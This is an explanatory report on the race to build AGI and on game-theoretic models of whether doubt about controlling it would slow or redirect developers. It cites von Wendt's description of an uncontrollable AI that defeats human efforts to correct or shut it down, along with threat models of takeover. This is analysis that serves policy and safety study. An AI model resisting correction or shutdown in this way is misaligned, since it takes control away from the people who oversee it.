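# The race to build advanced AI, and whether doubts about controlling it would slow or redirect it

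## The race, and how a change of belief is supposed to end it

A handful of companies, and to some extent the United States and China, are racing to build the first AI systems that can do most of the thinking that people do. Several of the companies' leaders also say that such systems could escape human control and endanger everyone. They keep building them, and one reason they give is that someone worse would otherwise get there first. One proposal for ending the race depends on developers coming to believe that nobody can control such systems. The idea is that they would then see nothing to gain by winning, and would stop or turn to safer kinds of AI.

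Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people in nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Authors define these thresholds somewhat differently, but the argument about control depends little on exactly where they are set.

### Who is racing, and for what

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* listed recent models from three of them: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. Astra matched Fable on one composite index of capability and trailed it by three points on another, which suggests that the leaders are close.

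"Race" here means competition in which each developer goes faster, or takes less care, than it would if it were alone. It is unclear whether the American and Chinese governments are racing in this sense, though American officials talk as if they were. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a commission that in 2024 urged a programme to acquire AGI like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. But they do not think that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it.

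What would the winner get? Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but they first reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
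- Some other actor is already racing, or probably will.

The advantage would come from large numbers of AGI systems, which could do most of the work in an economy, including research. The resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Being first matters more if AI systems can build more capable successors (recursive self-improvement), because a small lead might then grow quickly into one that nobody can close. AGI also appeals to companies, which expect profits, and to the many people who hope it will cure diseases and make everyone richer.

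The assumption about strategic advantage includes the word "controls". A developer who builds AGI but cannot control it gains no advantage, and the proposal to end the race by changing beliefs depends on this point.

The argument also depends on the difference between general agents and narrow tools. A general agent pursues goals over many steps, across most kinds of task, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A narrow tool does one kind of job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and pursues no goals of its own outside that job. Developers are racing to build general agents. Doubts about controlling them need not extend to narrow tools, so a loss of faith in control might redirect the work instead of ending it.

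### What would make an AI uncontrollable

The German novelist Karl von Wendt, who also writes about AI risk, offers a working definition in which an AI is uncontrollable if it can get round or defeat nearly all the measures people use to try to correct its decisions or limit its influence on the world. He describes this conflict as a "game of dominance", in which the AI works towards some state of the world and people who do not want that state try to redirect the AI or switch it off. The AI wins if it brings the state about anyway.

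To meet the definition, an AI needs the skills to beat its human opponents in the situation at hand, perhaps planning and manipulation. It also needs what von Wendt calls strategic awareness, the purely analytical recognition that it is part of its own plan, which lets it work out that a shutdown would defeat the plan. It can be poor at everything else, and it need not be conscious, hate anyone or be a superintelligence. A developer who means to stop just short of superintelligence might therefore stop too late.

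An uncontrollable AI might still do people no harm if its goals covered everything they need. Giving an AI such goals is the problem of alignment, and von Wendt thinks that nobody has solved it or is close to doing so. He therefore thinks an uncontrollable AI would very likely be a catastrophe in practice.

### The proposal as a chain

The idea that a change of belief could end the race consists of four claims, and it needs all of them.

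1. Developers race because they expect a prize that they will be able to control.
2. Evidence or argument can change that expectation.
3. People who change their minds act differently: they stop, slow down or build something else.
4. Enough of them do so to alter the pace or the direction of the whole field.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. A researcher may come to doubt that advanced AI can be controlled and still keep her job. If she resigns, a colleague without those doubts may replace her. A company may stop building advanced AI while a competitor continues.

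Some people expect to lose control of AI but don't conclude, as the proposal requires, that they should stop building it. In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against an American race for AGI, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) describes a small school of thought that expects machines to replace humanity and approves. He counts among its supporters Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development.

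### The case for relying on belief

Most plans for stopping dangerous AI rely on laws or treaties, and von Wendt accepts that these are hard to get and hard to enforce. A common objection to any such plan is the unilateralist's curse, which means that when any one actor can take a step alone, the most optimistic actor's judgement decides whether it happens. In 2023 he answered that people coordinate without enforcement all the time through common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A driver stops at a red light partly for fear of a fine, but she also drives through a green one without braking because she trusts the drivers on the crossing road to know the same rule. A banknote has value only because everyone expects everyone else to accept it.

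For the AI race to end, the leaders of the top companies would all have to know that if it continues, someone will probably build a misaligned and uncontrollable system. Each would also have to know that the others understand this. Von Wendt adds an even more basic requirement, that they know prevention is possible. As long as people think AGI is inevitable, each has a motive to build it before someone else does, and the belief may become self-fulfilling.

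He cites precedents on both sides. He says regulation of biological weapons and slavery followed a shared understanding that they were wrong. Climate change is also common knowledge, yet many companies and governments act as though it were not. Nor does he expect belief to be enough. To prevent an uncontrollable AI, there must be nobody who is both willing and able to build one. Common knowledge reduces the number who are willing, but controls on computing power would also be needed to limit who is able.

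Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the burden of proof on the builders. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) notes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. He could find no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that highly capable AI can be controlled, and he argues that it cannot be. He holds that nobody should develop the technology without such a proof, according to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's 2024 announcement of a book on the subject. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a developer must show that a new technology is safe before releasing it.

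To accept this demand, a developer would only have to notice that nobody has shown control to be possible, rather than be convinced that it is impossible.

Tegmark argues that the race to build AGI has no winner. He calls it a "suicide race" because, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, both sides would lose massively as soon as either built AGI, and the machines would take power from both. His reason is that he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He proposes that each government, out of national self-interest, hold AI to safety standards, as it already does with drugs and aircraft, and press ahead with the AI tools that meet them.

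In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, wonders why so many people are sure that rivals could not agree to stop, even if they wanted to. She names four people who race while saying that AI poses a huge and imminent risk: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if these four talked and decided that they all wanted one. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. The leader of China would also have to agree, and Grace asks what exactly the obstacle to that is.

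Her post consists mostly of such questions and contains no plan for checking that everyone keeps the bargain. It also differs from von Wendt's argument about where the difficulty lies. The four men already believe in the danger, or at least say they do, so in Grace's account the missing piece is a serious attempt to act on that belief together. The more usual view is more pessimistic. Connor Martin, writing in September 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even after the rivals had called for one.

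### Reasons to go on in spite of doubt

A developer who doubts that AGI can be controlled, but does not rule it out, may have a reason to speed up. Suppose a government does not know whether AGI is controllable and expects its rival to build it regardless. If AGI proves uncontrollable, the rival's system does the damage even if the government holds back. If it proves controllable, holding back gives the rival the benefits. On these premises, racing is the better choice however small the chance of control. The two choices are equally bad only if the government is completely certain that control is impossible.

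The case for racing is weakest in its assumption that the rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that one side's conduct influences the other's. If a second racer makes disaster more likely or brings it sooner, joining the race does harm even if the rival never stops. But that harm may not be enough to deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "suicide region" in which firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it.

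Warnings can also backfire. Someone who tells officials that a superintelligence could topple governments in an afternoon wants to scare them away from building one, but a defence ministry may conclude that it should have such a weapon itself.

Another argument for continuing is that others will build AGI anyway, so a careful developer should be in front. Tegmark quotes a version from Amodei, who proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would scale up quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that safety research may need the most capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants. If so, a developer who slows down also slows the work that would make AI safe. And if only the worried developers drop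 out, the least worried will determine how fast AI is developed.

Von Wendt calls the wish to build advanced AI first a fallacy, because if an uncontrollable AI destroys the world, it does not matter who built it. Tegmark says that Amodei and others who want democracies to lead agree with him that smarter-than-human machines could take over, and differ only in predicting that they themselves will not lose control. The main disagreement is whether a developer's care makes losing control less likely.

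In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to the assumption that stopping is safe. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a heart patient's decision about whether to risk an operation when the disease is fatal if untreated.

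His simplest model has one inequality. Without superintelligence, people now alive have on average about 40 years left. Suppose that superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

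(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. Much depends on the 1,400. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same inequality would put the limit at one in three.

That model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, some delay is often best, though usually not a long one. For many settings he would move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The calculation counts only people who are alive today. Including future generations would give human extinction far more weight, and he says that the model does not by itself imply any policy.

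Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work might move underground, or to less scrupulous developers. And campaigning for a pause might draw attention to the technology's strategic importance and so intensify the competition to build it.

### "Impossible in principle" and "not ready yet"

People who say that controlling superintelligence is impossible may mean that this can be proved mathematically from stated axioms, or they may mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy quotes this distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who admitted that he had always used the word in the weaker sense. Yudkowsky warned that a claim of strict impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He thought it more likely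 that the problem has a solution which nobody will find in time.

If control is impossible in principle, no amount of research will make superintelligence controllable. Believing this implies stopping, because more time would not help, a careful developer would have no better prospect of control than a careless one, and nobody could ever win the prize. Even in Bostrom's calculation, the best policy is never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly lowers it.

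People who believe that control is not ready yet think it can be achieved, but only with more time than the present pace allows. Their belief implies slowing down, or what many now call pacing, which means holding back frontier development so that safety work can keep up. On this view, whoever first learns to control superintelligence can still collect the prize, so developers may become more patient without giving up, and the arguments for staying ahead keep much of their force.

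Yampolskiy holds that control is impossible in principle, but he still wants more money for safety research because he thinks safer AI is worth having even if safe AI is impossible. Tegmark thinks methods of control are not ready yet, and he would wait another couple of decades for beneficial AGI if necessary. Von Wendt calls alignment very difficult, if it is possible at all, and asks developers not to build an uncontrollable AI at least until someone has solved alignment.

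When frontier developers express doubt, they frame it as "not ready yet". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each further threshold. Such limits make sense only if those proposing them expect the safeguards to be developed.

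## Formal models of racing and of doubt about control

Whether doubt about control would end a race depends partly on what each developer expects the others to do. Researchers usually study this with game theory. A model lists the players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The result is only as reliable as the assumed payoffs, and much of the disagreement among models of the AI race comes from different assumptions about what happens to a developer who holds back while another builds.

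### How competition wears down precautions

Much of the formal work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

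A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can easily overtake the others by cutting precautions.

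Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

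se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula comes to more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. When everything is public the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead Δ over the runner-up. It can afford s = Δ/e. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

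| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and more dangerous when more teams compete. Surprisingly, it is also more dangerous when teams know more about their own position and their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks that it would otherwise lack.

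There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is seldom weak. When skill and enmity both matter little, publicity can be safer than private knowledge. At μ = 1 and enmity 0.5, two teams face a risk of 42% if everything is public and 56% if each knows only its own capability.

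In later models, the race takes many steps. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), each team chooses at every step whether to follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping is faster, but the chance of a disaster grows with the number of times the winner has skipped. *To regulate or not* (2019) allows any number of teams and adds a chance that the public finds out about unsafe development and shuns the product. If one of two teams skips precautions and so works twice as fast, it takes two-thirds of the market in that round, instead of the half it would get by following them. A chance of exposure above one in four wipes out that gain, at least in interim profits.

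In the 2013 model, no team can decline to build AI, and a team that takes full precautions is certain to control what it builds but works more slowly. The model can show why a developer who knows how to control AI might skip the precautions, but it cannot represent a developer who thinks that nobody can control AI.

### A worked example

A simpler game brings in the option of stopping. The numbers below are an illustration and estimate nothing.

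Two developers each decide whether to build or stop. If anyone builds, control succeeds with probability p, and if it fails both developers lose C = 100. If only one builds and control succeeds, the builder gains V = 10 and the other loses L = 10. If both build and control succeeds, each has an even chance of winning or losing 10, an average of 0. If both stop, each gets 0.

| What happens | Expected payoff | p = 0.95 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.50 |
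|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build, the rival stops | 10p − 100(1 − p) | 4.5 | −12 | −45 |
| Both build | −100(1 − p) | −5 | −20 | −50 |
| You stop, the rival builds | −10p − 100(1 − p) | −14.5 | −28 | −55 |

At p = 0.95 this is a prisoner's dilemma. You do better by building whether the rival stops (4.5 against 0) or builds (−5 against −14.5). So both build and end up with −5 each, though both would have preferred that neither build.

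At p = 0.80 the race is an assurance game. If the rival stops, you want to stop too, because you would lose 12 by building alone. If the rival builds, you still want to build. So there are two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which they stop.

The switch happens where the expected value of building alone falls to zero, at pV = (1 − p)C, or p = C/(V + C). Here that is 100/110, or about 0.91. So a developer can be fairly optimistic about control and still prefer mutual restraint. If the catastrophe is a hundred times worse (C = 10,000), the switch happens at p = 0.999.

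Against a rival who will certainly build, though, C makes no difference, because you suffer any failure of control whether you join in or not. The difference between building and stopping is

[−100(1 − p)] − [−10p − 100(1 − p)] = 10p,

which is positive for any p above 0. Racing pays at p = 0.5 and, slightly, at p = 0.01.

Most developers are in between, neither sure that the rival will stop nor sure that it will build. Let q be your confidence that the rival will stop. Stopping is the better choice when

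q ≥ p/(10(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9, you need to be 90% confident that your rival will hold back before you do the same. At p = 0.8 you need 40%, and at p = 0.5 only 10%. This is the best formal case for relying on doubt about control, because even partial doubt reduces how much you need to trust your rival, and more doubt reduces it further.

The required trust also depends on how bad a developer thinks coming second would be. If losing to a rival who keeps control is as bad as the catastrophe itself, so that L is 100 instead of 10, the required trust rises from 40% to 79% at p = 0.8 and from 10% to 38% at p = 0.5. A company might accept second place more easily than a government that expects to be conquered if it loses.

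The model so far assumes that a second developer adds no danger. The result changes if two developers hurry each other, or if control just has two chances to fail. Suppose control succeeds with probability p when one developer builds and p − d when both do. Joining a racing rival is then worth 10p − 100d, so C no longer cancels, and stopping is better whenever d exceeds p/10. At p = 0.8, this means that if a second developer raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to more than 28%, stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does.

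At p = 0.95, the same change produces a game of chicken. If a second builder raises the risk from 5% to 15%, each developer wants to build if the other stops and to stop if the other builds. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down.

### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

The cancellation of C is the central result of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan. Two players are waiting to deploy an AGI worth V, and the one who goes first pays a cost I. The AGI is aligned with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is aligned, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. If it is misaligned, both lose D. Hence:

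leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). Deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is usually much higher. The "suicide region" lies between these two thresholds. In a winner-takes-all race (S = 0) with I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 100, players rush to deploy once the AGI is worth 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above about 26. A worse catastrophe widens the region, since raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 1.25 but lifts the upper one to about 251.

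Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike survives, so fear of a failed strike is a reason to hold back. In his model of an AGI race, waiting does not protect a state, because its rival's failure to control its AGI would ruin everyone.

The rush threshold still depends on π, even though D drops out of it. With the same numbers, the threshold is 1.25 when control has an 80% chance of success, 10 when it has a 10% chance, and 100 when it has a 1% chance. A player who comes to think control is nearly hopeless will wait, unless the prize is enormous. (The worked example lacks this effect only because building there is free.) This bears on Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, would hardly slow the race. He assumes that the accident would make people think a catastrophe was worse than they had supposed. If it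 also convinced them that control was less likely, they would wait longer under his own formula.

He would close the suicide region by changing the payoffs. If the leader alone had to pay a penalty for deploying a misaligned AGI, the losses would no longer cancel, and a penalty of 2D would postpone deployment until it benefited the two players jointly. He admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the damage from global ruin, but a smaller sum would still help. The winner could also share the prize. In the example above, the loser would need about 49% of it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies prize-sharing in the Armstrong model when all capabilities are public.

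Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, conclude nearly the opposite, that self-interest can lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Their preprint has not gone through peer review, and two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. If the winner raced, it causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and if it paused, there is no catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from a catastrophe. The chance of winning depends on which state is more capable, how uncertain the technology is, and a boost for a state that races while the other pauses.

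For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas from Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. Both thresholds fall if the prize for winning is smaller or the technology is more uncertain. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

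Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. This happens if the leader has an 88% chance of winning an even contest and C lies between about 1.4 and 3.6.

The prospect of catastrophe can deter a state from racing in this model because a state that pauses can still win. If two equal states both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18% chance of finishing first, and its own system would be safe, so the total risk falls to about 12%. A state that fears catastrophe enough will accept worse odds of winning in exchange for this three-point reduction in risk. Tan says that the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant because, in Tan's model, the follower cannot reduce the risk at all.

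The word "moratorium" is therefore a little misleading, since a pausing state still has some chance of building superintelligence, but takes full care in doing so. The model also assumes that full care removes the danger, which fits the belief that control is not ready yet. If control is impossible in principle, a pausing state that won would cause the same catastrophe as a racing one, so a state facing a determined rival would lose this reason to pause.

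It also matters who bears the loss from a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes an analysis of two players who each commit to safe or unsafe development throughout. Two safe players expect a payoff of 59 each. If only one plays safe, that player expects 5.4 whatever the risk, and the unsafe player expects 121.6 multiplied by the probability of avoiding disaster. Two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by that probability. Below a disaster risk of 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to play unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both playing safe and both playing unsafe are equilibria. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe, because a disaster destroys the unsafe player's earnings but leaves a lone safe player's 5.4 untouched. The safe player would lose that protection if the disaster struck everyone.

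### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Some models assume payoffs that almost guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any safety work that slows a country down makes it less secure, so both neglect safety. The paper leaves the risk of misalignment out of the payoffs, on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a prospective one. A loss of faith in control therefore could not change either country's behaviour in this model.

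In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing also need, and defend neither. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why anyone who accepts both assumptions should also accept that a race is extremely dangerous.

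The first is war. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to neutralise its deterrent would have grounds to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. It might also steal the research. The leader cannot keep its lead if theft is possible, but preventing theft makes an attack more likely.

The second reason, and the argument's strongest, is loss of control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if capability jumped very suddenly, because with gradual progress the other states would keep up or intervene. But control is also hardest after a sudden jump, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and there is little time to find new ones. So V and p in the worked example are not independent, since the conditions that make the prize large also make control less likely.

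The third is concentration of power. A system that could dominate foreign armies could also dominate the country that built it, and whoever commanded the system would have little need for elections or courts. Even if a country won the race and kept full control of its system, it might therefore lose the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did and would contradict their text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that the other will too. Verification could therefore support an agreement even if it were far from perfect. They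 think the large data centres a project needs would be easy to observe.

The argument does not depend on a payoff of exactly 10, however, and another of Katzke and Futerman's examples has a different result. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it. If it does not, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers domination by China as bad as human extinction. It therefore builds, preferring a 10% risk of the worst outcome to a 20% risk. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that states may put national survival before humanity's, but the result also depends heavily on how bad a state considers defeat. They assume that states want above all to survive, which makes both losing the race and losing control of AI more frightening. In the worked example, the same fear of defeat almost doubled the trust needed at p =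 0.8.

In a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, a prisoner's dilemma also becomes a coordination game once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference from his own result to timing, because the RAND model covers states deciding whether to start racing, while his covers states already in a race. But being in a race does not by itself stop a state from slowing down. Tan's result comes from the further assumption that the rival will continue regardless, which amounts to setting q to zero in the worked example.

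### Control that needs more time

In the worked example p is fixed, so waiting cannot improve it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to modelling the belief that control is not ready yet. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk never falls, and may rise, as that firm gets further ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

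The results depend on how dangerous a race would be, which they summarise in a single rate of disaster, λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps both at the safe pace.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is higher still, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed in all circumstances is not.

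With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the speed of a racing firm, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is fast, because firms that keep to its pace give up little growth. This complicates the proposal to end the race through doubt, since developers who think safety will soon catch up have more reason to pace themselves than developers who think it hardly moves. A leader whose systems are already far beyond what safety research can handle may race on, because waiting would take too long. The firms in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh say that pacing would be easier to support if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

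The danger does not cancel out in their model because the more capable firm determines how large it is. A leader that slows down makes both firms safer until the follower catches up. Above the upper cutoff, even a short period of added safety is worth having against a rival that never slows. In the middle zone, a leader slows only if it expects the follower to keep to the safe pace after catching up. One arrangement that works is for both firms to keep to the safe pace until either breaks it, then race forever.

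A firm can respond to a breach only if it sees one. Suppose new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm for some time before release. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm that cheats can build before its rival reacts. In part of the middle zone, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short. If racing is dangerous enough, pacing lasts however long the delay is.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge of rivals makes the race more dangerous. In their model each team chooses its precautions only once, so a team can learn how much risk it has to take but can't respond to a rival's move. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which makes a secret sprint less tempting. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while rivals are far from deployment, but to set off a sprint when one of them gets close. On this reading, transparency should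 help if it comes early enough for a response and if losing is bearable.

### When developers disagree

Most of these models give every player the same estimate of the risk. Real developers disagree, which brings in the unilateralist's curse, a term that Tan credits to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016). Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of judging control to be feasible, and that anyone who judges so will build. The probability that at least one builds is

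1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Catastrophe doesn't require any developer to be reckless. On average nine of the ten judge control to be infeasible, and if they are right, one developer's mistaken optimism is enough to cause it. To bring the probability that anyone builds down to about 10%, persuasion would have to reduce each developer's chance of optimism from 10% to 1%. Having fewer developers also lowers the probability that anyone builds, which is 27% with three developers who each have a 10% chance of optimism.

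The calculation assumes that developers make their judgements independently. In practice they read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their judgements are probably correlated. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the probability that anyone built would be only 10%. Doubt based on shared evidence therefore lowers that probability more than the same amount of doubt formed independently.

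An optimist can also draw developers who disagree with it into the race. In the worked example, if one developer puts p at 0.95 and the other puts it at 0.5, the optimist builds whatever the other does. The pessimist thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not and would much prefer that nobody built. But it knows that the optimist will build, which leaves it with a payoff of −50 for joining in and −55 for standing aside. It therefore joins in, and an outside observer could not tell from its conduct that it had doubts.

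The possibility that another developer is an optimist can be enough to make a pessimist race. A developer with p = 0.8 needs to be at least 40% confident that nobody else will build in order to hold back. If nine other developers each have a 10% chance of being optimists, the probability that none of them builds is 0.9⁹, or 39%, which falls just short if the nine are treated as a single rival. It therefore matters whether doubts about control are common knowledge, because a pessimist may race if it doesn't know that all the others are pessimists too.

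Tan adds a more troubling disagreement, in which each developer trusts itself more than its rivals. If a developer thinks its own system would be aligned with probability π₁ and a rival's with a lower probability π₂, going first carries an extra benefit of D(π₁ − π₂), which he calls the saviour premium. Because this premium grows with D, a worse catastrophe makes the developer hurry. In the earlier example, with D = 100 and a deployment cost of 1, a developer who rates itself at 80% and its rival at 75% has a premium of 5 and will deploy even if the AGI is worth nothing. He describes this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, though the mechanism is different, since the developer may be very pessimistic about AI in general and deploy only because it thinks its own precautions are better. A campaign that persuaded every developer that the others could not control AI would strengthen this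 motive, and developers would have to doubt themselves as well for it to weaken.

All these results depend on payoffs chosen by the modellers, and nobody has measured how a government weighs extinction against defeat. A model also cannot establish whether the rival is racing, and whether C cancels depends on this. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Rivals may therefore disagree about who is ahead, whereas most of the models assume they know. Roussel and colleagues concede that a state is not a single player, since its policy results from elections and many smaller contests.

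None of the models lets a developer turn to narrow tools instead, but the worked example can include that option. Suppose a developer who stops earns 5 from such tools as long as no catastrophe occurs. Each developer then gets 5 if both stop, while one who builds alone at p = 0.95 gets 4.5. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even though beliefs about control have not changed. If the rival builds regardless, however, the tools would have to be worth more than 10 for stopping to be the better choice.

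A model also cannot show where p comes from. In the example, a fall in p from 0.95 to 0.80 is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but the mathematics is the same whether a proof, an accident or a colleague's resignation causes the fall, and even if p never falls.

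## Experiments and war games

The models in the previous section assume that people work out their payoffs and act on them. Researchers have tested this in experiments where volunteers play for small sums of money, and in war games where players take the parts of governments and AI companies. Most of the laboratory experiments were designed with climate change in mind, but it matters just as much for AI whether people who expect a disaster hold back when each would gain by leaving the restraint to others.

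### A race between two players

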